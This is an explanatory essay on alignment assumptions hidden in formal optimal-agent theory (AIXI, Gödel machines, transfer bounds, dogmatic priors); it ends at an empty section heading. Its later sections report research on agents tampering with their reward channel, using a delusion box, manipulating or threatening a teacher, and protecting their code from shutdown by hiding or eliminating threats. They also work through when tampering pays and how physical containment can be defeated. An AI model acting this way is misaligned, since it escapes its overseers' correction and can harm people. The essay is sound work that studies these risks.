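# Where alignment assumptions hide inside formal definitions of optimal self-improving agents

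## What a proof of optimality is about

Since about 2000, AI theorists have written exact definitions of agents that act as well as possible, or that rewrite their own code only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. The two best known are AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent that takes every computable world into account, and the Gödel machine, the self-rewriting program that Schmidhuber described in *Gödel Machines* (2003). Both are mathematical objects, and they are interesting for what one can prove about them.

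The theorems about such agents are conditional. The agent does best relative to three things that someone has to supply: a utility function that scores what happens, a description of the world or of the possible worlds, and a method of search or proof. Alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what the people responsible for it want, depends on how those people would judge the result. A theorem about utility implies nothing about that judgement without a premise connecting the two.

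### The agent and its world

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes the set-up that most of this work shares. At each time step, an agent picks an action from a finite set, and its environment responds with a percept, which is whatever the agent receives. In reinforcement learning, the percept consists of an observation and a numerical reward. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far.

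A policy is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history. The action at step 1,000 may depend on everything that happened in the previous 999 steps, so a program that learns from experience still follows a single policy from start to finish.

The agent does not know which environment it faces. Its belief is a function that gives the probability of each next percept after any history and action. The belief it starts with is its prior. AIXI uses a universal prior, which gives some weight to every computable environment and more weight to those with shorter programs. A belief and a policy together fix the probability of every possible future, which is enough to calculate expected values.

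The last ingredient is the utility function, which assigns each history a number between 0 and 1. Later utility counts for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so the total is

u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a unit of utility ten steps away counts for about 0.35, and the total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10. A policy is optimal if, after any history, no other policy has a higher expected total. This definition does not restrict what the utility function rewards, so a function that rewards a blank screen has an optimal policy, as does one that rewards cured patients.

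### Axioms that are consistent and false

A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. Checking one is mechanical. The check establishes that the conclusion follows from the axioms, but not that the axioms are true.

*Gödel for Goldilocks* (2014) defines two properties of an axiom system. A system is consistent if no statement can be derived from it along with its negation, and sound if only true statements can be derived from it. Every sound system is consistent, since a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system need not be sound. Suppose a robot's axioms include the statement that a red lever switches on its charger, but an electrician swapped the wires last week. The axiom is now false, though no contradiction follows from it. The robot can give a valid proof that pulling the lever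 raises its utility, but pulling it will not. Searching for more proofs from the same axioms will not uncover the mistake. Somebody has to check the wiring, or the robot has to treat the axiom as open to evidence.

Logic has a purer example. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system containing enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency (*Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Suppose we add to such a system an axiom stating that the original system is inconsistent. This creates no contradiction, because if it did, the original system could prove its own consistency. The enlarged system is therefore consistent, even though its new axiom is false.

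*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) expresses soundness as a scheme covering every statement A: if the system proves A, then A. Consistency is the special case where A is a statement the system can refute. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem for self-improving agents assumes only that the axioms are consistent, but a proof that a rewrite is useful guarantees that the rewrite is useful in the actual world only if the axioms are also true there.

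### Where human judgement enters

A theorem in this area, stated in full, has the form "given this utility function, this class of worlds and this search method, the agent does best". People choose all three of these conditions.

The most obvious alignment assumption is in the utility function. Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by the utility function it starts with, "tacitly assuming" that this function captures what people want. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) distinguishes a developer's goal from the formal objective that stands in for it, and argues that a bound on how far a system falls short of the objective gives no bound on how far it falls short of the goal. The paper adds that the goal may not be representable as a utility function, since experiments find that people's choices systematically violate the axioms of expected utility. "Intended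 value" is therefore an idealisation. It means how the people responsible for the agent would judge an outcome if they understood it, whether or not anyone has written that judgement down.

The description of the world is also a choice. Schmidhuber's examples range from an environment drawn from any computable probability distribution to one that evolves in a completely predictable way. A narrow description makes proofs easier to find, but it is also more likely to exclude the real world, in which case the theorem doesn't apply to the agent's actual environment.

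The search method gets less attention. A Gödel machine's proof searcher, which generates candidate rewrites and looks for proofs about them, starts with a probability distribution over proof techniques and divides its time accordingly. Schmidhuber says explicitly that the machine's optimality is relative to the initial searcher the designer picks. That choice determines which improvements the machine finds first and which it never finds within its lifetime. It also affects which policies the agent can end up with, and so how much of the utility function has to be right.

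### The transfer condition

What would have to hold for a gain in utility to be a gain in intended value? A sufficient condition takes a few lines.

Let u(π) be the expected utility of a policy π and h(π) its expected intended value, both on a common scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that for every policy the agent could adopt, the two differ by at most some number ε. The agent now switches from policy π to policy π′. At worst, the utility function overrates the new policy by ε and underrates the old one by ε:

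h(π′) ≥ u(π′) − ε

h(π) ≤ u(π) + ε

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

h(π′) − h(π) ≥ [u(π′) − u(π)] − 2ε.

A gain in u above 2ε therefore guarantees a gain in h. A smaller gain guarantees only that any loss is less than 2ε.

Suppose ε is as small as 0.05. The old policy has u = 0.60 and h = 0.65, and the new one has u = 0.62 and h = 0.57. Both policies satisfy the bound, since u and h differ by 0.05 in each. The agent has a correct proof that switching raises u by 0.02, but the switch also lowers h by 0.08, which is a loss for the people it works for.

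However, these losses do not accumulate, because the inequality holds for any two policies, including the first and last in a long chain of rewrites. Even after a thousand rewrites, each with a proven gain in u, h can be at most 0.10 below its starting value. If each rewrite raises u by 0.02, six rewrites raise it by 0.12, so h must be at least 0.02 above its starting value.

The common scale is necessary because multiplying a utility function by ten, or adding a constant to it, changes its numerical distance from h without changing the agent's preferences. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) address this in their finite model by putting human and agent values on one calibrated scale, where 0 is the worst imaginable outcome and 1 the best. A discounted total fits this scale after multiplication by 1 − γ. Calibration requires a further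 judgement about what people value, which no theorem supplies.

Errors about the world also count towards ε. The agent calculates a policy's expected utility under its own belief, but the policy's value to people depends on the actual world. These two values differ by at most the error from the wrong belief plus the error from the wrong utility function. An agent with a perfect utility function and a prior that misjudges policies by up to 0.05 is therefore in the same position as the agent in the example.

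Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a more general result about how much one can lose by choosing whatever scores highest on a proxy, an imperfect substitute for the true objective. Their bound is the sum of two terms. The first is small as long as at least one good option is not badly underrated, and the second is the largest overestimate among all the options. If the proxy is never off by more than ε, each term is at most ε, so the loss is again at most 2ε. Underrating most of the good options does little harm if one of them gets a fair score, but the optimiser may pick a bad option if even one has a greatly inflated score.

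### A bound without exceptions

The alignment assumption in the transfer condition is the phrase "for every policy the agent could adopt", and the rest of the condition is arithmetic. The guarantee no longer holds if the phrase is weakened to "for nearly every policy", which a developer could hope to establish by testing.

Cross and colleagues prove this for a model in which researchers test an agent's values before deploying it. The agent passes if, for a state of the world drawn from a continuous distribution, the probability that its value function differs from the human one by more than a tolerance α is less than β. However small α and β are, some value function passes the test even though optimising it ever more strongly drives human value to its minimum. One such function is the human value function with a very thin spike added at the state people rate lowest, so that the agent rates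 that state highest. Random sampling will almost always miss the spike, but a strong optimiser will find it because it searches for the highest-rated state.

Their railway example shows the same thing with four states, set by two switches that an agent controls. People value both trains going straight at 0.9, the two states with one unnecessary turn at 0.7 and 0.4, and both trains turning, which causes a crash, at 0. An agent that agrees on the first three states but values the crash at 1 is right about three quarters of the states and will cause the crash. The result shows only that such a value function exists. Cross and colleagues call their spiked function unnatural and make no claim about how often training would produce one.

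A uniform bound is unlikely to hold in practice. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, considered definitions that cap the gap between proxy and true reward at a constant everywhere, and rejected them because in many realistic cases the gap can be arbitrarily large in some states. They require only that the proxy correlate with the true reward over the situations that some ordinary base policy encounters. For example, average vehicle speed is a fair proxy for short commutes as long as people drive roughly as they do now. From this assumption and a penalty for departing from the base policy's behavior, they derive a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. But the agent no longer looks for the best of all policies, so the optimality theorems don't apply to it.

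*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an inequality that limits how much a proxy's expected error can change when a new policy stays close to a base policy. If the error always lies in an interval of width M, and the new policy is at a Kullback–Leibler divergence d from the base policy (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are), the expected error changes by at most M√(d/2). With errors between −0.05 and 0.05, M is 0.10, so keeping d to at most 0.02 limits the change to 0.01. The proven proxy gain of 0.02, which could otherwise hide a real loss of 0.08, then guarantees a real gain of at least 0.01. The inequality still requires the error to be bounded everywhere.

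One could instead require that a gain in the proxy utility never be a loss in the true one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call such a proxy unhackable. They show that over the set of all policies, including randomised ones, a proxy is unhackable only if the two reward functions rank every policy alike or one of them is constant. Smaller sets of policies can allow other unhackable proxies. In their example, a robot cleans any selection of three rooms that its owner values equally. Rewarding it for the attic and bedroom alone is safe, since no selection that scores higher is ever worse for the owner. Rewarding it for the attic alone is unsafe, since the robot then prefers a clean attic to a clean bedroom and kitchen. The safe proxy ignores one room, a third of the scale, so a uniform bound would guarantee very little about it. The transfer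 condition is therefore sufficient for safe improvement but not necessary.

Specifying a safe utility function may also take a great deal of information. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a lower bound on how much information a fixed objective must carry about the true one if a highly capable agent is to pursue it without catastrophe. The bound grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes that must be listed in case the first ones prove unattainable. For an agent that maintains the software of an energy grid, the paper suggests that picking out a single outcome would take terabytes and that the list would need perhaps millions or billions of outcomes. Its main theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. This is a severe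 assumption because human preferences have a great deal of structure, and the paper's extension, in which outcomes fall into clusters of equal value, relaxes it only partly.

### Why theorists leave the goal open

Definitions that take the utility function as given deliberately separate competence from goals, and there is a good defence of this. A proof that an algorithm finds the shortest route on any map doesn't need to show that the map is accurate, and it would be much less useful if it covered only one map. Schmidhuber's theorem holds for "any formalizable utility function" for the same reason. Everitt and colleagues set aside most details of architecture and treat perfect rationality as the limit that increasingly intelligent systems approach, so that they can ask what a perfectly rational system would do if it could rewrite itself. They also concede that an agent that never corrupts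 its own goals is little comfort if it started with poor ones.

A conditional theorem is still useful for diagnosing failures. If an agent meets the theorem's conditions and people dislike the result, the fault must lie in the utility function, the description of the world, or a search that stopped before finding something better. Without the theorem, the agent's incompetence would be another possible cause.

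The separation is less clean for agents that improve themselves. A better searcher reaches more policies, and the bound has to hold for all of them. A utility function that was within 0.05 of intended value for everything a weak agent could do may be far off for something only its successor can do. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly argues that when AI systems revise their own means of improvement, guarantees established for one version of the mechanism "must be checked again" for the next. A designer who settles the goal first and adds competence afterwards has to re-estimate ε at every step.

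## AIXI and the reward signal

AIXI combines two older theories. Sequential decision theory gives the best action for an agent that knows the probability of every outcome, and Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction supplies probabilities to an agent that doesn't know them. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the resulting agent in one line. It acts for m steps. At step k it takes an action aₖ and receives a percept with observation oₖ and reward rₖ. It chooses its action by this rule:

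aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖ,rₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘ,rₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^−ℓ(q)

The round brackets after each max and Σ show what it ranges over.

The last sum covers the possible worlds, each represented by a program q for a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The sum includes a program if, given the actions a₁ to aₘ, it outputs exactly the percepts received so far and the future percepts under consideration. Its weight under the universal prior is 2^−ℓ(q), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. The agent learns by permanently eliminating programs that output a wrong percept.

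Suppose only three programs, of 2, 3 and 5 bits, match the history so far. Their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. The next percept contradicts the shortest program. The weights of the other two are still in the ratio 4 to 1, so the agent now gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%.

AIXI plans by alternating max and Σ, maximising over its own actions and averaging over percepts, which it does not control. The alternation follows the order of events, so each action can depend on earlier percepts, and exploration needs no separate rule. For example, suppose going left always gives a reward of 0.5, while going right gives 0 in the 3-bit world and 1 in the 5-bit world. With one step remaining, going right has an expected reward of only 0.2, so AIXI goes left. With n steps remaining, it could go right once, learn which world it is in, and then keep to the better direction. That plan has an expected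 total reward of 0.6n − 0.4, compared with 0.5n for always going left, so AIXI tries going right whenever more than four steps remain.

No computer can run AIXI exactly, and Hutter describes it as more a formal definition than an algorithm. But by 2012 one approximation had learned to play tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

### What AIXI is best at

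AIXI makes no assumption about its environment "except that it is sampled from a computable distribution", according to *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an earlier introduction to the theory. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) states that no agent has a higher expected total reward than AIXI when that reward is averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Other agents can still beat it in particular environments. In the example above, if the 3-bit world is the real one, an agent that always goes left earns 0.5 more than AIXI, which spends a step finding out which world it is in.

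Hutter also reports that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some, and that a variant of AIXI is self-optimising: in the long run it earns as much reward as an agent that knew the environment from the start, wherever this is possible. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that a badly chosen universal prior can prevent AIXI from ever learning to act optimally, so these guarantees are weaker than they sound.

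Shane Legg and Hutter turned the weighted average into a measure of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Informally, they take intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Formally, the score of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ(μ) 2^−K(μ) V(π, μ)

Here μ ranges over all computable environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1, and V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of π in μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length of the shortest program that describes it. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, has a very low score because it does well at chess and badly at everything else.

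AIXI has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, but this is not independent evidence that it is intelligent. Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an earlier ranking of agents, which Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations. The measure is a weighted average of reward across environments, which AIXI maximises by definition. Critics also dispute the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify giving simple environments more weight.

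Perrier (2025) observes in *Quantum AIXI* that later proposals for general AI typically either try to approximate AIXI or criticise its assumptions. Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter and Legg, treat AIXI as the endpoint of a scale that runs from human-level AI through superintelligence. They also suggest that training a large model to predict text can be seen as a limited approximation of universal prediction, to which explicit planning could be added, as in AIXI. They consider these arguments neither complete nor conclusive, and they acknowledge the criticism that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for a system that has to be useful in this one.

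### Where the goal sits

For Genewein and colleagues, an environment includes both how the world changes and a reward function, which assigns a number to what happens. AIXI knows neither in advance, so it learns what to pursue the same way it learns how the world changes, by predicting its percepts. The square bracket in Hutter's equation contains only rewards. The people who want something from the agent appear only as part of some program q, which does not distinguish them from the rest of the environment.

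Legg and Hutter deliberately chose to convey goals through a reward channel. A built-in goal would limit each agent to one task, and explaining a goal in words would require an agent that understands language. Rewards avoid both problems, much as a trainer can teach a dog tricks with treats. They note that they "have not said anything about what causes different levels of reward to occur". Their measure of intelligence doesn't restrict what is rewarded either. An environment that rewards curing a patient and one that rewards harming the same patient have programs of nearly the same length, so they count about equally. An agent that excels at both scores higher than one that refuses to harm the patient.

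Whoever sets up the reward channel therefore has to link reward to intended value. Hutter imagines AIXI controlling a humanoid robot whose reward combines its battery level, the condition of its body, and marks from a teacher. He expects it to learn even from a crude teacher, as long as the reward is biased in the right direction. That requirement is an informal version of the transfer condition, and it has to cover everything the robot can do, including to the teacher. Hutter's list of likely behaviors includes "manipulate or threaten teacher to give more reward". Later theorists have replaced the reward with other utility functions, an extension that *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes as potentially important for alignment.

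A reward signal can fail people even when nobody interferes with it. A cleaning robot with a working dirt sensor may push dirt under a carpet, because the sensor measures only visible dirt and the robot's owner wants a clean room. The robot may also tape over the sensor, which is reward tampering, often called wireheading. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) separates the two problems because they need different remedies. A better reward function would fix the first, but preventing tampering requires a design in which the agent does not control its reward signal and cannot gain control of it.

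In a real machine, the reward function is a program that something else can rewrite. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares such rewriting to a 1954 experiment in which researchers placed an electrode in the pleasure centre of rats' brains. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that an AI with the hacking skills to take over the computer it runs on could tamper with its reward in this way.

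Whether tampering pays is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose honest work earns an agent 0.8 per step. The agent can instead spend one step, with no reward, on seizing the channel, and then receive 1 at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two policies are worth

honest work: 0.8 / (1 − 0.9) = 8

tampering: 0 + 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9

For any discount factor γ, honest work is worth 0.8/(1 − γ) and tampering is worth γ/(1 − γ), so tampering is worth more whenever γ exceeds 0.8. At γ = 0.99, for example, honest work is worth 80 and tampering 99. An agent that gives future rewards more weight therefore has more reason to tamper. Hutter's equation adds up rewards without discounting, which makes tampering worth more whenever more than five steps remain. A penalty for tampering does not help if it arrives as a low number on the same channel, because the agent has already replaced that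 number with a 1.

On the transfer condition's 0-to-1 scale, the tampering policy has a utility of 0.9. If the agent does nothing useful after seizing the reward channel, the policy's intended value is 0. Any uniform bound on the difference between the two must then be at least 0.9, which guarantees almost nothing.

Hutter thought that AIXI would probably not "take drugs", his phrase for hacking its own reward system, since death would follow and the long-term reward would be small. This is correct if tampering soon disables the agent. In the example with γ = 0.9, the agent has to collect the false reward for at least 21 steps before tampering yields more reward than honest work. But a machine can overwrite one number in its memory without damaging anything else. Hutter also refers readers to a paper that reaches a different answer.

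### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) place a device called a delusion box between the world and an agent modelled on AIXI. Each of the agent's actions has two parts. One part acts on the world as usual, and the other is a program that the box applies to observations before the agent receives them. At first, the program leaves the observations unchanged. The agent does not initially know that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to consider the box's existence highly probable. They then compare four agents that differ only in their utility functions and in how they weigh the future.

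The reward-seeking agent sets the box to output the maximum reward of 1. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least P per step. Not using it gives at most P × r + (1 − P), even if every world without a box gives the maximum reward. The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. This threshold is about 0.83 when r is 0.8.

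The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves that value. It programs the box to display the shortest series of observations that counts as success. If the display takes 3 steps and the real work takes 10, a 1 in 128 probability that the box exists is enough to make trying the box worth as much as doing the work.

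The prediction-seeking agent gains utility each time it correctly predicts its next observation. The real world is hard to predict, so the agent has the box output something monotonous.

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can. If it used the delusion box constantly, it would see only observations it had written itself and learn nothing about the world outside. Ring and Orseau argue that the optimal version of this agent will not use the box consistently. They conclude that a knowledge-seeker may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, because it alone behaves as designed.

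The knowledge-seeker does pursue its utility function in the real world, but that function contains nothing about what people want. If it can learn a great deal by wrecking a city's water supply, its utility function gives it a reason to do so. Making the agent care about the world behind the box closes one gap between utility and intended value, but doesn't specify which changes to that world are good.

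Ring and Orseau present most of their results as "statements" backed by "arguments" and don't claim the rigour of theorems. They also remark that a Gödel machine's design would not prevent an agent from using the delusion box. Using the box does raise a reward-seeker's utility, so the requirement to prove that a change is an improvement would not stop it.

### From reward to survival

So far, the agent loses nothing by using the box. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau place the agent's code inside the environment, which can read and overwrite it. They add a survival agent, whose utility is 1 whenever its original code is intact and 0 otherwise.

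Ring and Orseau show that, in a simplified case, the reward-seeker can end up behaving like the survival agent. The reward-seeker's code is either the original or that of a "simpleton", a program that always takes the same action and sets the box to output 0. With its original code, an optimal reward-seeker sets the box to 1 and always receives 1. After the environment installs the simpleton, the reward is always 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the original code is intact, which is also the survival agent's utility function. Since the two agents also have the same horizon, the same behavior is optimal for both. This equivalence covers an agent that already knows its environment, but Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to expect a learning agent to approach the same behavior over time.

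The incentive can be strong. An agent that receives a reward of 1 per step, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and no risk of interruption, has a future worth 100. If there is a 1% chance at each step that someone will switch it off for good, its future is worth about 50. Reducing that chance to 0.1% raises the value to about 91. Because the reward per step is already at its maximum, the agent can gain more only by reducing the risk.

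The reward-seeker is also well placed to defend itself, because it has to falsify only the reward and can still observe its surroundings. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace their observations, which blinds them to threats. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeker might first look for a safe state, which it could reach by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. The knowledge-seeker has to keep learning as well as protect its code.

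### The message and what it refers to

Ring and Orseau give their agent a delusion box. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would find its own way to tamper with its reward, because of what it can and cannot learn from that signal.

Suppose that whenever operators are satisfied, they press a button that sends the agent a reward of 1. The agent can explain its past rewards with a distal model, in which reward depends on whether people are satisfied, or a proximal model, in which reward is whatever number reaches its memory. As long as the operators press the button honestly, both models predict the same rewards. Their predictions differ if the agent presses the button itself. If it does so and records a 1, the result contradicts the distal model and fits the proximal one. No test can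 contradict the proximal model, because the result of any test is a number in memory, and the proximal model identifies reward with that number.

Cohen and colleagues claim that the agent can never separate the reward message from what it refers to. The agent may conclude that people were satisfied because the reward was sent, and "no observation can refute that". More feedback doesn't settle the matter, since it arrives through the same channel.

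An agent that is unsure which model is right can still find it worthwhile to test them. In the earlier example, let p be the probability it gives to the proximal model. A test costs one step's reward. If the proximal model is right, the agent receives 1 at every step afterwards, and if not, it goes back to honest work at 0.8. The test is worth making whenever

p > 4(1 − γ)/γ

The threshold is 0.44 at γ = 0.9 and 0.04 at γ = 0.99. A patient agent can therefore believe that reward very probably depends on people's satisfaction and still have good reason to try the button.

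### Six assumptions and who denies them

Cohen and colleagues need six separate assumptions to conclude that this ambiguity is dangerous to people, and each assumption is open to a different objection.

The argument assumes that a sufficiently advanced agent generates hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human does. People can see that pressing the button themselves would produce reward, so such an agent would too. Critics who study how training shapes goals object that trained systems need not pursue reward. During training, reward changes a system's parameters so that the behavior that earned it becomes more likely. The resulting system may pursue whatever accompanied reward, such as winning at chess. It might understand that it could seize the button and still leave it alone, just as a person may refuse a drug they expect to enjoy because they do not want it to change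 what they care about. This objection accepts that the agent can form the hypothesis but denies that it has a reason to act on it.

Defenders of the argument reply that some tasks cannot be done well without working out what produces reward. An agent that gets fifty attempts at each of many unfamiliar video games has to treat the score as evidence about what counts as success. A policy that does well across such games acts as if it were pursuing reward, whatever its motives. This reply is convincing about scores within a game, but it doesn't show that the same policy would go on to investigate the computer that stores the score. Some of the critics also expect an advanced system to seize the button, but to stop people from changing its goals. The objection doesn't affect AIXI itself, which maximises reward by definition, but it remains uncertain how closely trained systems resemble AIXI.

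Cohen and colleagues also assume that the agent understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on that understanding. Several proposed designs don't fit this assumption. A quantilizer chooses at random from the better actions a person might take, rather than looking for the best one. A risk-averse agent judges each action by a pessimistic estimate and may avoid an experiment that could go badly. A system trained purely to imitate people doesn't plan toward reward. Cohen and colleagues discuss all three and have concerns about each. For instance, a quantilizer stays close to human behavior, which may limit its capability.

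The argument also requires that the agent have no strong initial bias against the proximal model. A chess program that has only ever encountered chess positions may not meet this condition, because "winning produces reward" is a much shorter description than one that includes a computer, a memory cell and the electrical signals between them. If the longer description is 20 bits longer, a universal prior gives it odds of about one in a million, far too low to justify a test at γ = 0.99. But an agent that works in the physical world has to model computers and people anyway. If the proximal model then takes only 3 extra bits to describe, its probability is 1/9, well above the threshold of 0.04.

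The argument also assumes that the agent can test the two models at little loss to itself. Myopia, a design in which the agent cares only about the near future, targets this assumption. In the example, no test is worthwhile for an agent whose discount factor is 0.8 or lower, but such an agent is of little use for long projects. Operators could also make failure worse for an agent by permanently shutting it down if they catch it in an unsuccessful attempt. At γ = 0.9, this raises the threshold for p from 0.44 to 0.89, which deters an agent in doubt but does little to deter one that is confident of success.

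The next assumption is that an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out. Strict physical containment is an attempt to supply such an argument. One could seal the agent and its operator in a room during each task, and end the task if anything threatens the seal. If the agent can reach the source of its reward only through a barrier it cannot cross in time, it cannot tamper with the reward, however clever it is. This protection depends on the room, so connecting the agent to the internet removes it.

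The remaining assumption is that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat a less capable one in any contest that it is possible to win. People who doubt that AI will ever outwit human institutions reject this assumption. It affects how much harm tampering would do, because people would switch off an agent that seized its reward but couldn't defend it. Cohen and colleagues expect a contest over resources, because more energy and equipment would make the agent's reward more secure. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarises their conclusion that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would outcompete people for resources such as energy, leaving none for growing food. Cohen asks there whether lawmakers could prevent the deployment of such agents, and whether researchers could design advanced agents that avoid the paper's assumptions.

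## AIXI and the choice of prior

Suppose AIXI's reward signal worked perfectly and always matched what people want. AIXI's actions would still depend on its universal prior.

That prior gives more weight to worlds with shorter programs, and a program's length depends on the language it is written in. The reference machine, the universal Turing machine that runs the programs, fixes that language. If a world takes 10 bits to describe on one machine and 30 on another, its weight is about a million times smaller on the second.

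This disagreement is limited because a universal machine can run programs written for any other if it first reads a compiler, a translation program of some fixed length c. Changing machines therefore lengthens any description by at most c bits.

That limit is enough for prediction. If a predictor faces a sequence of bits from an unknown program and always guesses whichever next bit has more weight behind it, each wrong guess eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The correct program always survives, so if it is K bits long, the predictor makes at most K wrong guesses. A different reference machine adds at most c to this number, however long the sequence is. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) lists the choice of machine as one of two well-known problems with Solomonoff's theory, and gives the response that different priors converge as data accumulate.

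### One irreversible action

An agent is in a worse position than a predictor because it learns only what follows from the action it took, while a predictor learns the right answer after every guess. An agent can also lose all future reward through a wrong action, whereas a predictor loses one point for a wrong guess.

Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), illustrates this with two worlds. In one, going left at the first step gives a reward of 0 forever, and going right gives the maximum reward of 1 forever. In the other, the rewards are swapped. The agent sees nothing beforehand that distinguishes the two worlds, so its choice depends on its prior. Whichever direction it chooses, in one of the worlds it gets 0 forever when it could have had 1.

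Small differences between priors can matter as much as large ones. Suppose AIXI runs a water plant, earns an average reward of 0.8, and has never opened a certain valve. Opening it would permanently change the reward, to 0.9 if the valve is harmless or to 0 if it floods the plant. If the probability of a flood is p, opening the valve has the higher expected reward when 0.9(1 − p) > 0.8, or p < 1/9.

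Both hypotheses fit everything AIXI has observed. On one reference machine, the program that includes the flood is 2 bits longer than the harmless one, so p is 1/5 and AIXI leaves the valve shut. On another it is 4 bits longer, so p is 1/17 and AIXI opens the valve. The two extra bits raise the limit on the predictor's mistakes by at most two, but here they lead AIXI to take an action that risks the plant.

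### The dogmatic prior

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI has no counterpart to the limit on how much a bad prior can harm prediction. Its main construction, the dogmatic prior, makes AIXI follow any computable policy the designer picks, as long as that policy still yields reward.

The construction starts from an ordinary universal belief ξ, a policy π and a small number ε. Leike and Hutter define a world ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent deviates. The new belief mixes the two, giving ν probability 1/(1 + ε) and ξ probability ε/(1 + ε). It is still universal because every computable world keeps some weight.

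If ε = 0.01, ν has a probability of about 99%. Suppose π is a poor policy with an expected average reward of only 0.02. Leaving π earns nothing in ν and at most 1 under ξ. Since ξ has a probability just below 1%, the expected reward for leaving is less than 0.01. AIXI therefore stays with π, even if leaving would actually earn a reward of 1.

Experience does not correct this, because ν and ξ make identical predictions while the agent follows π, so no percept changes the odds between them. The agent could test the threat only by deviating from π, but because of the threat, it expects to lose too much reward by doing so.

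Leike and Hutter apply this to a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit. A policy that gets every third bit right receives an average reward of 1/3. With a prior that is dogmatic about this policy, AIXI also gets only a third of the bits right, which is worse than tossing a coin. An agent that maximizes only the next reward is immune, because the prospect of losing later rewards does not affect its choices.

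The dogmatic reference machine is hard to dismiss as strange because it is close to an ordinary one. Programs for the ordinary machine need only log₂(1/ε) extra bits, rounded up, to run on the dogmatic one, which is 7 bits for ε = 0.01. For a predictor, the change is nearly harmless. Translating in the other direction takes more bits the more complex π is, so a rule requiring short compilers both ways would exclude elaborate dogmas. It would be less effective against a simple one, such as "never act". The rule also needs a reference machine to measure against, so someone would still have to choose one. Leike and Hutter report that one attempt to define a natural machine, by how easily universal machines simulate one another, failed because the calculation has no stable solution.

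If the agent has a finite lifetime, the result covers every policy, so for any policy π there is a universal prior under which AIXI follows π. Only finitely many histories fit into m steps, and π has positive expected reward after each of them. The designer can set ε below the smallest of these values, and AIXI will then never deviate from π. By the same reasoning, a policy of doing nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence if the measure uses a suitable prior.

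A designer could deliberately make AIXI dogmatic about a policy π that people consider safe. However, the designer would first have to write out the whole policy, and AIXI would then add little. The dogmatism also weakens when the expected reward from π falls below ε, so the agent might then abandon the safe policy.

### Every policy is Pareto optimal

AIXI is also Pareto optimal whatever its prior, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal, including one that always takes the same action.

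Suppose another policy, π′, seems to beat policy π. Then there is a first history after which the two choose different actions and π′ gains by it. An environment can reproduce this history, then give a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever otherwise. This environment is computable because it needs to store only one finite history and one action. π′ does worse than π there, so it does not beat π everywhere. The proof works for any π because the class of environments is large enough to include one that favours each policy.

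Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice of reference machine. Hutter had earlier proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal.

### What survives, and what exploration costs

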